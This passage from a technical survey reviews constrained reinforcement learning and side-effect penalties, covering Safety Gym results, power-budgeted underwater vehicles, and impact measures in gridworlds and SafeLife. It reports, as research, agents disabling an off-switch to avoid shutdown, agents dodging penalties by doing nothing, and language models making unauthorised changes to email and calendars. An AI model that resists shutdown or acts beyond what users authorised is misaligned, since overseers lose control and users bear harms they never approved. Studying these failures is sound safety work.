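Real training is noisier than this example but has the same problems. Under the standard rule, Stooke and colleagues saw overshoot or slow oscillation in most of the robot tasks they tried. A larger step size removed the oscillation but lowered the return, because the multiplier swung between extremes and the robot could not learn its task steadily. Adding a proportional term reduced violations while keeping returns high over a wide range of step sizes. On one hard task, it achieved combinations of high return and low total violation that the standard rule did not achieve at any step size. On another, adding a derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

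Constrained policy optimisation, which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, calculates a new penalty coefficient at each update instead of keeping a running multiplier. It considers only policies close to the current one, estimates how return and cost would change among them, and looks for the best policy whose estimated cost is within the limit. A bound on how much the returns of two similar policies can differ nearly guarantees compliance at every update. In practice, the program also has to try shorter and shorter steps until it finds an acceptable one, which takes time.

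### Early results from Safety Gym

Safety Gym, which Ray and colleagues released in 2019, was the first widely used test of these methods. It has three simulated robots: Point, which turns and moves on a flat surface; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs and twelve joints. The three tasks are to reach a series of targets, press a series of buttons, and push a box to a series of targets. Each pairing of robot and task comes in two versions with different densities of hazards, which makes 18 environments. The layout changes at random every episode, so a robot can't memorise a safe route.

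An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and each step with an unsafe contact costs 1. Ray and colleagues set the limit at 25, so a compliant robot touches hazards in at most 2.5% of its steps on average. They started from two general-purpose training algorithms that keep each policy update small, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), and added a Lagrange multiplier to each. They then divided every return by the return of PPO trained without any limit, and every excess over the limit by PPO's excess:

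| Method | Return, all 18 | Excess cost, all 18 | Return, fewer hazards | Return, more hazards | Return, Doggo only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without a limit | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.354 | 0.126 | 0.0 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.509 | 0.153 | 0.054 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.946 | 0.621 | 0.552 |

The Lagrangian methods removed about 97% to 98% of the excess cost but lost most of the return. Constrained policy optimisation kept much more of the return, largely because it did not keep to the cost limit. With Doggo, its excess cost was slightly higher than that of PPO with no limit. Ray and colleagues attributed this to errors in the method's approximations, and noted that their result contradicted the 2017 paper that introduced the method.

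The cost limit alone does not explain the 0.24. PPO without a limit learned to walk Doggo to its targets, but PPO-Lagrangian got no reward with the same robot. A robot that barely moves touches few hazards, so it can stay within the limit without learning its task. Ray and colleagues concluded that the constrained algorithms struggled to learn safe walking. Stooke and colleagues later got better results with Doggo just by changing the multiplier rule, which confirmed that some of the lost return was due to the training method. Ray and colleagues used only three random seeds per environment and tuned the settings by hand, so small differences between the methods mean little.

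### What a tighter limit costs

Spoor and colleagues measured whole trade-off curves between return and cost, because results at a single limit can't show how return depends on the permitted cost. They used eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. In four tasks, a Point robot circles, drives to targets, presses buttons or pushes a box. In the other four, simulated bodies called Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant run as fast as they can and incur costs for breaking a speed limit.

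For each task, they trained PPO with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, using ten random seeds for each multiplier. The seed determines the random numbers in a training run, such as the network's initial weights. They then tested three methods at two cost limits per task: a fixed multiplier chosen from the first set of runs to match the limit, the standard gradient update, and a PID update. In total, they made 2,480 training runs of 35 million steps each. To give the multiplier the same meaning in every task, they used a technique from Stooke and colleagues that rescales the updates so that reward and cost have equal influence on the policy at $\lambda = 1$.

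Average return plotted against average cost gives the trade-off curve. Where the curve is steep, tightening the limit is expensive, and where it is flat, the robot can become safer at little loss. Two of the tasks differ sharply in this respect:

| Task and cost limit | Fixed multiplier | Gradient update | PID update |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle, limit 25 | return 45.2, cost 4.8 | return 41.8, cost 19.9 | return 46.1, cost 23.4 |
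| PointCircle, limit 10 | return 43.4, cost 3.9 | return 42.4, cost 9.6 | return 41.3, cost 4.1 |
| PointGoal, limit 25 | return 23.8, cost 25.5 | return 22.8, cost 25.5 | return 24.7, cost 30.8 |
| PointGoal, limit 10 | return 5.8, cost 8.5 | return 6.6, cost 9.1 | return 22.3, cost 27.5 |

On PointCircle, where the robot circles inside a bounded area, tightening the cost limit from 25 to 10 lowers the best compliant return only slightly, from 46.1 to 43.4. On PointGoal, the same tightening cuts the gradient update's return by about 70%, from 22.8 to 6.6. The robot there loses about one unit of return for each unit of cost it avoids, roughly seven times as much as on PointCircle. This is probably because hazards in the goal task often lie between the robot and its target, so a robot that avoids them has to take long detours or give up some targets.

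Spoor and colleagues describe the PointCircle curve as steep below a cost of about 20, which is hard to reconcile with a return of 43.4 at a cost of 3.9. They smoothed the curves and averaged them over seeds, which may have distorted the shape, so the individual results seem more reliable here.

The slope also varies within a task. For Hopper, the curve is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. With the gradient update, raising Hopper's limit from 25 to 400 increased its average return from 1,682.5 to only 1,682.9. A method tested at one limit may therefore seem to sacrifice almost no return or a great deal, depending on the limit chosen. Spoor and colleagues recommend testing at several limits.

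### How often the robots complied

None of the three methods met the limit of 25 on PointGoal. The fixed multiplier and the gradient update exceeded it by only about half a unit, which a designer might accept or correct by setting a slightly lower limit. The PID update exceeded it by almost 6, and with a limit of 10, its average cost was nearly three times the limit.

This result is weaker evidence about PID control than it seems, because Spoor and colleagues set the proportional and integral coefficients to only 0.0001 and the derivative coefficient to zero. Stooke and colleagues, using the same rescaling on the original PointGoal task, used a proportional coefficient of 0.1, a thousand times larger. With such small coefficients, the multiplier probably rose too slowly to control the cost. Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one configuration, though they say it is the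 most common one in practice.

Across all eight tasks and both limits, the gradient update kept average cost within the limit in 12 of 16 cases, compared with 9 of 16 for the other two methods. All four of its misses were at a limit of 25, and the highest average cost among them was 27.8. By this measure the gradient update, which is the standard rule, works fairly well despite its tendency to oscillate.

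These figures are averages over ten training runs, but a designer who trains a robot once gets the result of a single run, and the runs varied widely. On PointCircle with a limit of 25, the PID runs had an average cost of 23.4 and a standard deviation of 6.6. If their costs follow a bell curve, about four runs in ten break the limit even though the average is below it. On HalfCheetah with a limit of 400, the fixed-multiplier runs had an average cost of 284 and a standard deviation of 428. Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than the one they need, which would add a margin of safety but lower performance by an amount that depends on the slope of the curve.

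Choosing a fixed multiplier to give a particular cost was also hard. On PointCircle, the multiplier chosen to give a cost of 25 gave 4.8. Spoor and colleagues attribute such misses to smoothing, but the problem from the two-route example, where no coefficient gives the required cost, could also contribute. Choosing each multiplier also required the results of 250 earlier runs, which few designers could carry out.

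The measured curves fall short of the best trade-offs physically possible. When Spoor and colleagues raised Ant's cost limit from 25 to 400, the average return fell under both adaptive methods, from 3,387 to 2,727 with the gradient update and from 3,332 to 2,204 with the PID update. The best attainable return can't fall when a limit is relaxed, because any policy that meets the old limit also meets the new one, so training must have missed better policies. In a preliminary test on PointCircle, a different learning algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), also produced a worse trade-off curve than PPO. A measured curve therefore depends on the training method as well as the task, and a better method may give up less return to meet the same limit.

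### Newer ways to set the multiplier

Two methods from 2026 try to make the penalty respond sooner. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from an awkward property of the Lagrangian. If the policy stays fixed, the exact solution for the multiplier is zero whenever cost is below the limit and the highest permitted value whenever cost is above it. The standard rule avoids this all-or-nothing response only by moving slowly. Their method, SDLA, instead calculates a new multiplier in every round by minimising

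$$\tau \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{(R-\lambda C)/\tau}\big] + \lambda\,(d - c) + \frac{\lambda^2}{2\beta}$$

$R$ and $C$ are the discounted return and cost of a single episode, $c$ is the average of $C$ over the current batch, and $\tau$ and $\beta$ are constants. The last term discourages large multipliers and makes the response smooth. Unless the answer is zero or the permitted maximum, it satisfies

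$$\lambda = \beta\,(c + m - d)$$

where $m$ is a second average of the costs, which gives more weight to episodes with a high penalised return. If every episode costs the same, then $m = c$, and the penalty starts as soon as cost passes half the limit.

Yu and colleagues compared SDLA with PPO-Lagrangian on speed-limited running tasks with a cost limit of 25, using five seeds. With SDLA, cost exceeded the limit in 6.7% of training updates for Ant and 13.0% for Walker2d, compared with 38.7% and 41.7% with PPO-Lagrangian. The final return for Ant was almost the same, at 3,200 with SDLA and 3,206 with PPO-Lagrangian. SDLA's multiplier changed more than ten times as much per update as PPO-Lagrangian's, so keeping the cost steady does not require a steady multiplier. SDLA's extra calculation added about 1.5% to the training time.

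Some of this improvement comes from aiming below the limit, since the final average costs were between 14 and 21 for a limit of 25. To test whether this explained all of the improvement, Yu and colleagues built a variant with a fixed threshold at half the limit. For Ant, the variant still exceeded the limit in 24.8% of updates, so the rest of the design seems to help as well.

In the same experiments, the speed limit reduced return when the reward was for running fast. SDLA earned 54% of the return of PPO without a limit for Ant, 44% for HalfCheetah, 50% for Walker2d and 72% for Hopper. For Swimmer, it earned 97% while average cost fell from 165 to 20, although the Swimmer results varied widely between seeds.

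Yu and colleagues also used HASARD, a benchmark of six tasks at three levels of difficulty in which the agent sees through a first-person camera. SDLA kept its average cost within the limit in all 18 settings. PPO-Lagrangian did so in only 3 and a PID version in 9, though the PID version never exceeded the limit by more than about 5%. In one setting, SDLA earned a reward of 19.5 at a cost of 12.8, while PPO without a limit earned 9.7 at a cost of 109. Although a limit can't raise the best attainable reward, it can apparently steer training away from a poor strategy.

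SDLA therefore improves compliance during training, where the standard rule is weakest. It is less clear whether it changes the trade-off between reward and compliance, because Yu and colleagues did not test it on PointGoal, where a tight limit reduced reward so much.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, give every state its own multiplier. A single multiplier penalises cost equally everywhere, which can make a robot too cautious in open space and not cautious enough near a hazard. Because there are infinitely many states, a second neural network has to estimate the multipliers, and this makes the oscillations worse. An excessive penalty at a hazard spreads to safe places nearby, and later training can erase the penalty for a hazard that the robot no longer visits.

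Their method, ALaM, adds a penalty on the square of the violation, which takes effect immediately, while the multipliers are still adjusting. It also trains the second network towards an explicit target value for each state, because ordinary gradient steps on a network's weights can move its output by the wrong amount. They set a strict limit of 0.1 on the expected discounted cost from any state. With a discount factor of 0.99, this allows about one unsafe step in a thousand, compared with 25 in a thousand in Safety Gym.

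ALaM gave the best overall combination of return and cost across eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks and five seeds, while two older constrained methods struggled to stay within the cost limit even on PointGoal. Zhang and colleagues rescaled the scores within each task, so their comparison ranks the methods but doesn't show how much return was lost by meeting the limit. They also write that PID control often fails to beat the standard rule, but their source is an earlier version of Spoor and colleagues' study. In their own tests, PID control did reduce the oscillations, but it often lowered return too.

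### A power budget for underwater vehicles

The parcel robot's problem was to use less electricity, which is only loosely related to hazards and speed limits. Wang, Tao and Liu (2026) studied a closer problem in *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They trained controllers for three simulated vehicles: one with six thrusters, one with eight, and a hybrid with tilting propellers that can also fly. Each vehicle had four tasks, which were to hover at a set point and to follow a figure of eight, a circle and a spiral, giving twelve combinations in total.

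The experiment compared three versions of PPO. The first received only the task reward. The second received an additional reward of $w\,e^{-\lVert a \rVert}$ at each step, where $\lVert a \rVert$ is the overall size of the thruster commands and $w$ is a fixed weight. The third had a limit on average electrical power in watts and a multiplier adjusted by the standard gradient update.

The version with the power limit used the least power in all twelve combinations, 14% to 65% less than the version with only the task reward. The hybrid vehicle saved the most. On the spiral, its power fell from 2,378 to 834 watts, while its success rate rose from 99% to 100% and it followed the path more closely. The six-thruster vehicle used 19% less power on the figure of eight, and its success rate rose from 71% to 92%.

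Savings this large without worse task performance suggest that the original controllers wasted power. Nothing in their training discouraged power use, and they tended to make rapid, jerky corrections. The power limit made the commands smoother in all twelve combinations, but by very different amounts. The average squared change from one command to the next fell by 74% when the eight-thruster vehicle hovered, but by only 4% when the six-thruster vehicle followed the circle. The second vehicle still used 23% less power, so jerkiness was not the only source of waste. The vehicles could generally use much less power without performing worse, whereas the PointGoal robot lost return for almost every hazard it avoided. The clearest exception was the hybrid vehicle's hovering task, where power fell by 61% but the success rate also fell, from 71% to 56%. Wang and colleagues explain that holding position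 precisely takes strong corrections, which the power limit prevented.

The fixed reward for small commands did not reliably reduce power use. In six of the twelve combinations, it led to higher power use than the task reward alone. When the hybrid vehicle hovered, power rose from 1,908 to 2,029 watts and the success rate fell to 18%.

One reason is that the size of the commands is a poor measure of power use. In the simulator, a thruster's power rises roughly as its thrust to the power of 1.6, and reverse thrust uses more than forward thrust. If thrust were proportional to the command, one thruster at full strength and eight thrusters at 35% each would have the same $\lVert a \rVert$, but the eight would use about 50% more power. The shape of the reward is another problem. Reducing $\lVert a \rVert$ from 2 to 1.8 adds only $0.03w$ to the reward, while reducing it from 0.2 to 0 adds $0.18w$.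 The reward therefore provides little incentive to reduce large commands slightly, and mainly favours commands close to zero.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the power limit's advantage comes from its adaptive multiplier. Their experiment can't establish this, because the two versions differ both in what they measure and in how they set the coefficient. Testing a third version with a fixed penalty on measured watts would have separated the two explanations. With a suitable coefficient, that version might have done nearly as well as the power limit.

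The study also provides stronger evidence that power use fell than that the vehicles stayed within a budget. Wang and colleagues argue that a designer can state a budget in watts and rely on training to meet it, but they do not report the budgets they set, so readers can't check whether the vehicles kept to them. They report variation between test episodes rather than between training runs. Given the spread Spoor and colleagues found between seeds, a second round of training could produce noticeably different savings, although a reduction in all twelve combinations is unlikely to be due to chance.

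## Gridworld agents penalised for side effects

The underwater vehicles saved power because their designers knew which quantity to limit, but designers often don't know this. Someone who rewards the parcel robot for deliveries may forget about the vase in the corridor or the trolley that the robot could wedge in a doorway, and nobody could list every possible accident in advance. Researchers have therefore looked for a single penalty that discourages side effects in general, meaning changes to the environment that the task does not require. They have tested such penalties mostly in gridworlds, where it is easy to check what an agent has disturbed.

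### A score the agent never receives

In these experiments, the agent trains on the task reward minus a general penalty for changing things. The experimenters also record a hidden score, which drops if the agent causes one particular kind of damage, such as breaking a vase. Neither the reward nor the penalty is specific to vases, so an agent that takes a detour to avoid breaking the vase must be responding to the general penalty. Leike and colleagues introduced hidden scores of this kind in 2017 with AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments.

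Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the penalised reward as

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s'$ is a baseline state, which represents how things would or should have been, $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and $\beta$ is a fixed coefficient. They prefer a penalty to a strict constraint because some tasks require irreversible changes. A robot can avoid breaking a vase by walking round it, but it has to break eggs to make an omelette. A ban on irreversible actions would rule out the omelette however large the reward, while a penalty would still allow it if the reward were large enough.

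### Measuring a change

The simplest way to measure deviation is to check whether the agent could still get back to the baseline state. This measure, called unreachability, is seriously flawed because the penalty reaches its maximum after one irreversible action, so the agent is penalised no more for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one.

Relative reachability instead counts how many states the agent has put out of reach:

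$$d_{RR}(s; s') = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{z} \big[R(s'; z) - R(s; z)\big]_+$$

The sum covers all $M$ possible states $z$, and the small plus sign means that a negative difference counts as zero. $R(x; y)$ is the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$. It equals $\gamma_r^N$ if the quickest route takes $N$ steps, where $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor, and zero if there is no route. Suppose a world has ten states, all reachable from the baseline. If the agent pushes a box into a corner and four of them become unreachable, the undiscounted penalty ($\gamma_r = 1$) is 0.4.

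Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a broader measure called attainable utility preservation. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary rewards $R_1, \dots, R_n$, which can be as arbitrary as a random number between 0 and 1 for each state. The agent never pursues these rewards. It only estimates $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$, the most it could collect of reward $R_i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then did its best. The penalty, $D(s,a)$, compares these estimates with the ones for doing nothing, written $\varnothing$:

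$$D(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\,Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\,\big|$$

The agent then trains on the task reward minus a multiple of this penalty, divided by a scale $S(s)$, which is the total it could still attain after doing nothing:

$$R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{D(s,a)}{S(s)}, \qquad S(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$$

Here the designer sets $\lambda$ in advance, so it is not a Lagrange multiplier. Suppose there are two auxiliary rewards, and doing nothing leaves 10 of one and 6 of the other attainable. Pushing a crate into a corner changes these to 4 and 7. The penalty is $6 + 1 = 7$ and the scale is $10 + 6 = 16$, so at $\lambda = 0.67$ the agent's reward falls by $0.67 \times 7/16$, or about 0.29.

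Turner and colleagues reason that random rewards could protect a vase because abilities are linked. For example, spilt paint on a factory floor gets in the way of almost anything one might want to do there. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals would then probably also preserve its ability to pursue the goal its designers should have given it.

### Rescuing a vase and then breaking it

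The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of measure. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is also penalised for changes it didn't cause. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state can't be restored, so the agent has an incentive to take the dish off the belt. The researchers call this interference.

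An inaction baseline, the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing all episode, avoids interference but creates a different problem called offsetting. In another gridworld, a vase travels along a belt and will break at the end, and the agent earns 50 for taking it off. In the baseline the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. Suppose the deduction is 1 per step and 15 steps remain. An agent that leaves the vase off the belt ends up with 35. If it puts the vase back, it keeps the 50 and avoids most of the deduction.

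The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. Each action then incurs a penalty once, and the agent gains nothing by undoing a rescue. However, comparing only these immediate states can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. To catch this, the program has to simulate a period of inaction from both the actual state and the baseline state and compare the results.

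Doing nothing can also cause harm. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where a driver who did nothing would crash at any moment. If the agent is penalised for deviating from what would happen if it did nothing, and that is a crash, it incurs no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats.

They trained agents with every combination of measure and baseline and rescaled the hidden score so that desired behaviour scored 1 and undesired behaviour scored 0. With no penalty, agents scored 0.8 in the sushi task and 0.98 in the vase task. Relative reachability with a starting-state baseline scored 0 in the sushi task, and its discounted version with an inaction baseline scored 0 in the vase task, so a badly designed penalty was much worse than none. In a task where agents had to push a box aside, agents without a penalty pushed it into a corner. So did agents with the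 unreachability penalty, because moving the box in any direction incurred the maximum penalty. Relative reachability and attainable utility, with the stepwise baseline, scored close to 1 in all three tasks.

For each penalty and each task, however, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of $\beta$ and kept the one with the best hidden score. They also gave the program a perfect simulator to predict the effects of inaction. Their results show which incentives each design creates when $\beta$ is well chosen, but a designer who can't measure the damage would have to choose $\beta$ some other way.

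### Five gridworlds and an off-switch

Turner and colleagues used five small levels. In the first, the agent risks pushing a crate into a corner, and in the second it risks bumping into a person who is pacing. The third has an off-switch that ends the episode unless the agent disables it within two steps. The fourth has the vase on the belt. In the fifth, a pallet is moving towards a person, and the agent should leave the pallet alone. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal or rescuing the vase, and the side effect lowers the hidden score by 2.

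An agent that completes the task and causes the damage therefore scores −1, while one that does nothing scores 0. In the off-switch level, the agent can reach the goal only by disabling the switch, so the best possible score is 0 and the right behaviour is to accept being switched off.

By default the agent had 30 random auxiliary rewards and $\lambda = 0.67$. Most versions could plan nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the level. The model-free version had no such model and learned by trial and error. The table shows which versions behaved in the best available way:

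| Version | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Attainable utility, with planning | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Attainable utility, model-free | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Attainable utility, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Attainable utility, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
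| Attainable utility, decreases only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability (2018 design) | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

The vase and pallet levels test whether a penalty introduces bad behaviour, so an agent with no penalty passes both. The version of relative reachability tested here failed the vase level because it used the inaction baseline. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five levels if it used their baseline and penalised increases in reachability as well as decreases. The comparison is therefore mainly evidence for those two design choices, and is weaker evidence on whether attainable utility is a better measure than reachability.

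Penalising increases in attainable auxiliary reward matters when an agent can disable its off-switch. An agent that does so can collect more of almost every auxiliary reward than one that has been turned off, so a penalty on decreases alone does not deter it. Penalising changes in both directions discourages the agent from resisting shutdown, but Krakovna and colleagues point out that it also discourages useful changes.

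The model-free version failed the off-switch level because it compared acting with doing nothing for a single step. With an auxiliary reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on and a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch immediately makes a total of 250 attainable. If the agent waits one step, it can still disable the switch on the next, so 249 remains attainable by Turner and colleagues' calculation. The penalty is the difference of 1, which scaling reduces to less than 0.003. The planning version compares what happens if the agent continues to do nothing after each choice. The agent stays on if it has disabled the switch and is turned off if it has not, so the penalty is large enough to deter it from disabling the switch.

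Five random auxiliary rewards were enough for good results in these levels. This supports the idea that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals are linked, because if the values of different goals were unrelated, the designer would need an enormous number of random rewards before one resembled "don't wedge the crate in the corner". However, the levels have only dozens of states, so a stuck crate affects a large share of what the agent could do.

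The coefficient $\lambda$ has a practical upper limit of 1. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can collect no auxiliary reward, so every $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is zero and the penalty equals the scale. The final step is then worth $1 - \lambda$, which is 0.33 at the default setting and negative once $\lambda$ exceeds 1. Doing nothing never incurs a penalty, so above that limit the agent never finishes. Turner and colleagues suggest that a designer could therefore start with a high coefficient and lower it until the agent does something useful. This would be a cautious way to tune the penalty without seeing the hidden score, provided that safe and useful behaviour appears before unsafe behaviour.

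### Penalty sweeps in SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduces a harder test of that condition, based on Conway's Game of Life. On a grid of cells, an empty cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three are. Small disturbances can therefore spread a long way. The agent moves around the grid, adding or removing cells. Its task may be to create patterns in marked squares, remove red cells, or just find the exit.

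The levels contain green patterns that the task reward ignores. The hidden score measures how much the agent has disturbed them. At the end of an episode, the program runs the level for another 1,000 steps, does the same for a copy in which the agent never acted, and calculates how far cells would have to move to turn one average pattern into the other. Wainwright and Eckersley insist that nobody should train on this measure or penalise contact with green cells specifically, since an agent would then learn only to pass the test.

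During training, agents received a penalty of $\lambda$ for every cell that differed from its starting state. Each entry below gives the share of the task completed, followed by damage to green patterns as a fraction of the maximum. Spawners are cells that keep producing new yellow cells at random.

| Task | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation, static level | 48%, 0.35 | 42%, 0.21 | 26%, 0.13 |
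| Removal, static level | 76%, 0.27 | 70%, 0.19 | 49%, 0.12 |
| Creation, with spawners | 48%, 0.27 | 29%, 0.23 | 3%, 0.07 |
| Removal, with spawners | 76%, 0.28 | 29%, 0.10 | 1%, 0.01 |

In static removal levels, the penalty at $\lambda = 1$ reduced damage by almost a third with a small loss of performance. In levels with spawners, the agents became safe only by giving up the task. At $\lambda = 0.5$ in the removal task, disturbance of the yellow patterns rose from 0.09 to 0.91, because the agent destroyed new cells to bring the level closer to its starting state. The same kind of interference occurred on a smaller scale in the sushi task.

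Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* reports finer sweeps over the coefficient and combines the results into one number:

$$\text{score} = 75\,(\text{reward}) + 25\,\Big(1 - \frac{\text{length}}{1000}\Big) - 200\,(\text{side effects})$$

An agent that does nothing for 1,000 steps scores 0. In pattern creation with spawners, every agent in the sweep scored less than that. Some earned a fairly high reward and some caused little damage, but none did both. Applying the same formula to Wainwright and Eckersley's unpenalised creation agent, which took 867 steps on average, gives $36 + 3.3 - 54$, or about −15.

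Comparing an agent with the do-nothing agent shows whether its work was worth the damage. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) distinguishes this use of inaction, as a level of performance to beat, from its use in impact penalties, as a state of the world to measure changes against. Whether an agent beats inaction also depends on how heavily damage is weighted in the score. With a weight of 100 instead of 200, the agent that scored −15 would score about 12.

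Pattern removal was easier, and most agents had positive scores. When the coefficient was below about 0.35, its exact value made little difference to performance or safety. Above that, performance dropped quickly, but side effects fell to almost nothing only when the coefficient was higher still. In between, the agents were both less useful and less safe. A designer who started with a high coefficient and gradually lowered it, as Turner and colleagues had suggested, would get an idle agent and then a damaging one, with no good one in between.

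Some of the collapse must be a failure of training, because the agent does worse on both counts than one with a smaller penalty. An abrupt switch alone would not be surprising, since the two-route delivery robot also jumped from one behaviour to another at a single coefficient, but the robot's choices lay on the best available trade-off.

Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, found a similar result with a coefficient of 0.3. In removal levels that change on their own, the penalised agent caused very little damage but failed to learn the task. They also trained a second, cautious agent only to avoid side effects, then penalised the agent doing the task when its action probabilities were very different from the cautious agent's. Trained this way, the agent learned the removal task, even when the cautious agent had trained only on a different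 task in static levels. On static levels, this method did about as well as the ordinary penalty.

In the navigation task, the agent's only goal is to reach an exit. It can go through fragile green patterns or through yellow ones that soon regrow after a disturbance, so a safe agent should choose yellow. Weights & Biases varied the penalty and the discount factor, but no combination produced an agent that reliably chose yellow. Larger penalties tended to reduce the damage, but it remained substantial. In Wainwright and Eckersley's earlier test, a penalty coefficient of just 0.1 cut the share of levels completed from 64% to 6.7%, while damage to green patterns stayed about the same, at 0.65 compared with 0.62. Their agent had no memory and often got caught in loops even without a penalty, so navigation was already hard for it. A starting-state penalty also suits this task poorly, because it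 counts every changed cell equally, whether or not the pattern will recover.

### Attainable utility preservation in SafeLife

In theory, attainable utility preservation handles this distinction better. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, prove that if an agent can move between two states in at most $k$ steps each way, the attainable total of any reward between 0 and 1 differs between them by at most

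$$\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}$$

At $\gamma = 0.97$, a change that takes two steps to undo can shift an attainable total by at most 1.97, while an irreversible change can shift it by up to 33. The agent therefore incurs only a small penalty for moving a crate out of the way and putting it back.

SafeLife has billions of states, so the original method of learning values for dozens of random rewards was impractical. The new version used a single auxiliary reward. The agent first took 100,000 random steps, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning how much of this reward it could obtain from each situation. Finally, it trained on the task with a penalty coefficient that rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1, so that it could learn something useful before the penalty became significant.

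Compared with PPO without a penalty, the results were:

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Creation, static, few green patterns | slightly higher | 28% of PPO's |
| Creation, static, more green patterns | lower | 63% of PPO's |
| Removal, static | about the same | about 75% of PPO's |
| Creation, with spawners | 111% of PPO's | 39% of PPO's |

The last row is the most striking because every agent in the penalty sweep did worse than inaction on this kind of task. Agents with a starting-state penalty usually earned no reward there. If the same proportions held for Wainwright and Eckersley's unpenalised agent, its combined score would rise from −15 to about 29. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different levels and training.

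The higher reward is similar to the result for the simulated robots, which sometimes earned more under a cost limit. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have sped up learning by acting as a hint. On the static removal task, the simple starting-state penalty reduced side effects much more than attainable utility preservation did, though it also earned less reward. Nothing in that task moves except through the agent's actions, so counting changed cells is very close to the hidden score.

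This only partly answers the earlier failures. The main comparison tested agents on the same eight levels they had trained on. In a separate experiment, where every episode took place in a new level, attainable utility preservation still caused less damage than PPO in all its settings. But side effects generally rose with the number of levels. Results also depended on which levels the program generated. With the default settings, side effects were 28% of PPO's in the main comparison and just over half of PPO's in the later experiment on the same task.

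The method was also just as sensitive to its coefficient. With a final value of 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. Using more auxiliary rewards made the results worse, the opposite of what happened in the small gridworlds, and Turner and colleagues could not explain why. They didn't test navigation, so we don't know whether an agent trained with their penalty would have learned to walk through yellow patterns and spare the green ones.

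### Where impact penalties stand

Recent papers mostly borrow parts of these methods and do little to extend the SafeLife tests. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) still uses the stepwise inaction baseline in its side-effect penalty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks five objectives and places a version of attainable utility preservation above the task reward but below deference to humans. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) cites relative reachability as a precedent but takes a more direct approach, in which developers label each operation a software agent can perform by how reversible it is. These labels require no estimates of distant states, but someone has to write them, and general penalties were originally proposed to avoid that kind of list.

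In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) criticise the original method for providing no principled way to choose the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ and no guarantee about how often violations occur. They replace the auxiliary values with scores from several independent evaluators, and raise $\lambda$ after each violation and lower it otherwise, much as a Lagrange multiplier is adjusted. In a text-based game, a language model with no penalty committed avoidable ethical violations at a rate of 21.5% and earned a reward of 54. With a target of 10%, the rate was 10.9% and the reward 49, while always choosing the least harmful option earned 35. However, the method has to observe violations to adjust $\lambda$, and the gridworld experiments were difficult because violations were not observed.

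Agents can still avoid penalties by doing nothing. *RLVP* (2026), which trains language-model agents with penalties, advises designers to penalise specific, checkable actions and never a lack of progress, because the easiest way for an agent to avoid unproductive steps is to take no steps at all. It also recommends keeping the task reward as the main signal. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) notes that a system that is completely shut down meets any limit on risk but fails any minimum requirement for service. A low side-effect score therefore means little unless the evaluation also measures how much work the agent did.

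Hidden scoring has moved from gridworlds to office software. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 language models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and checked every change they made against a list of what the user had authorised. The models had no side-effect penalty, so the study does not show whether one would help. They made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that counted as successful. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although their success rates were five percentage points apart.

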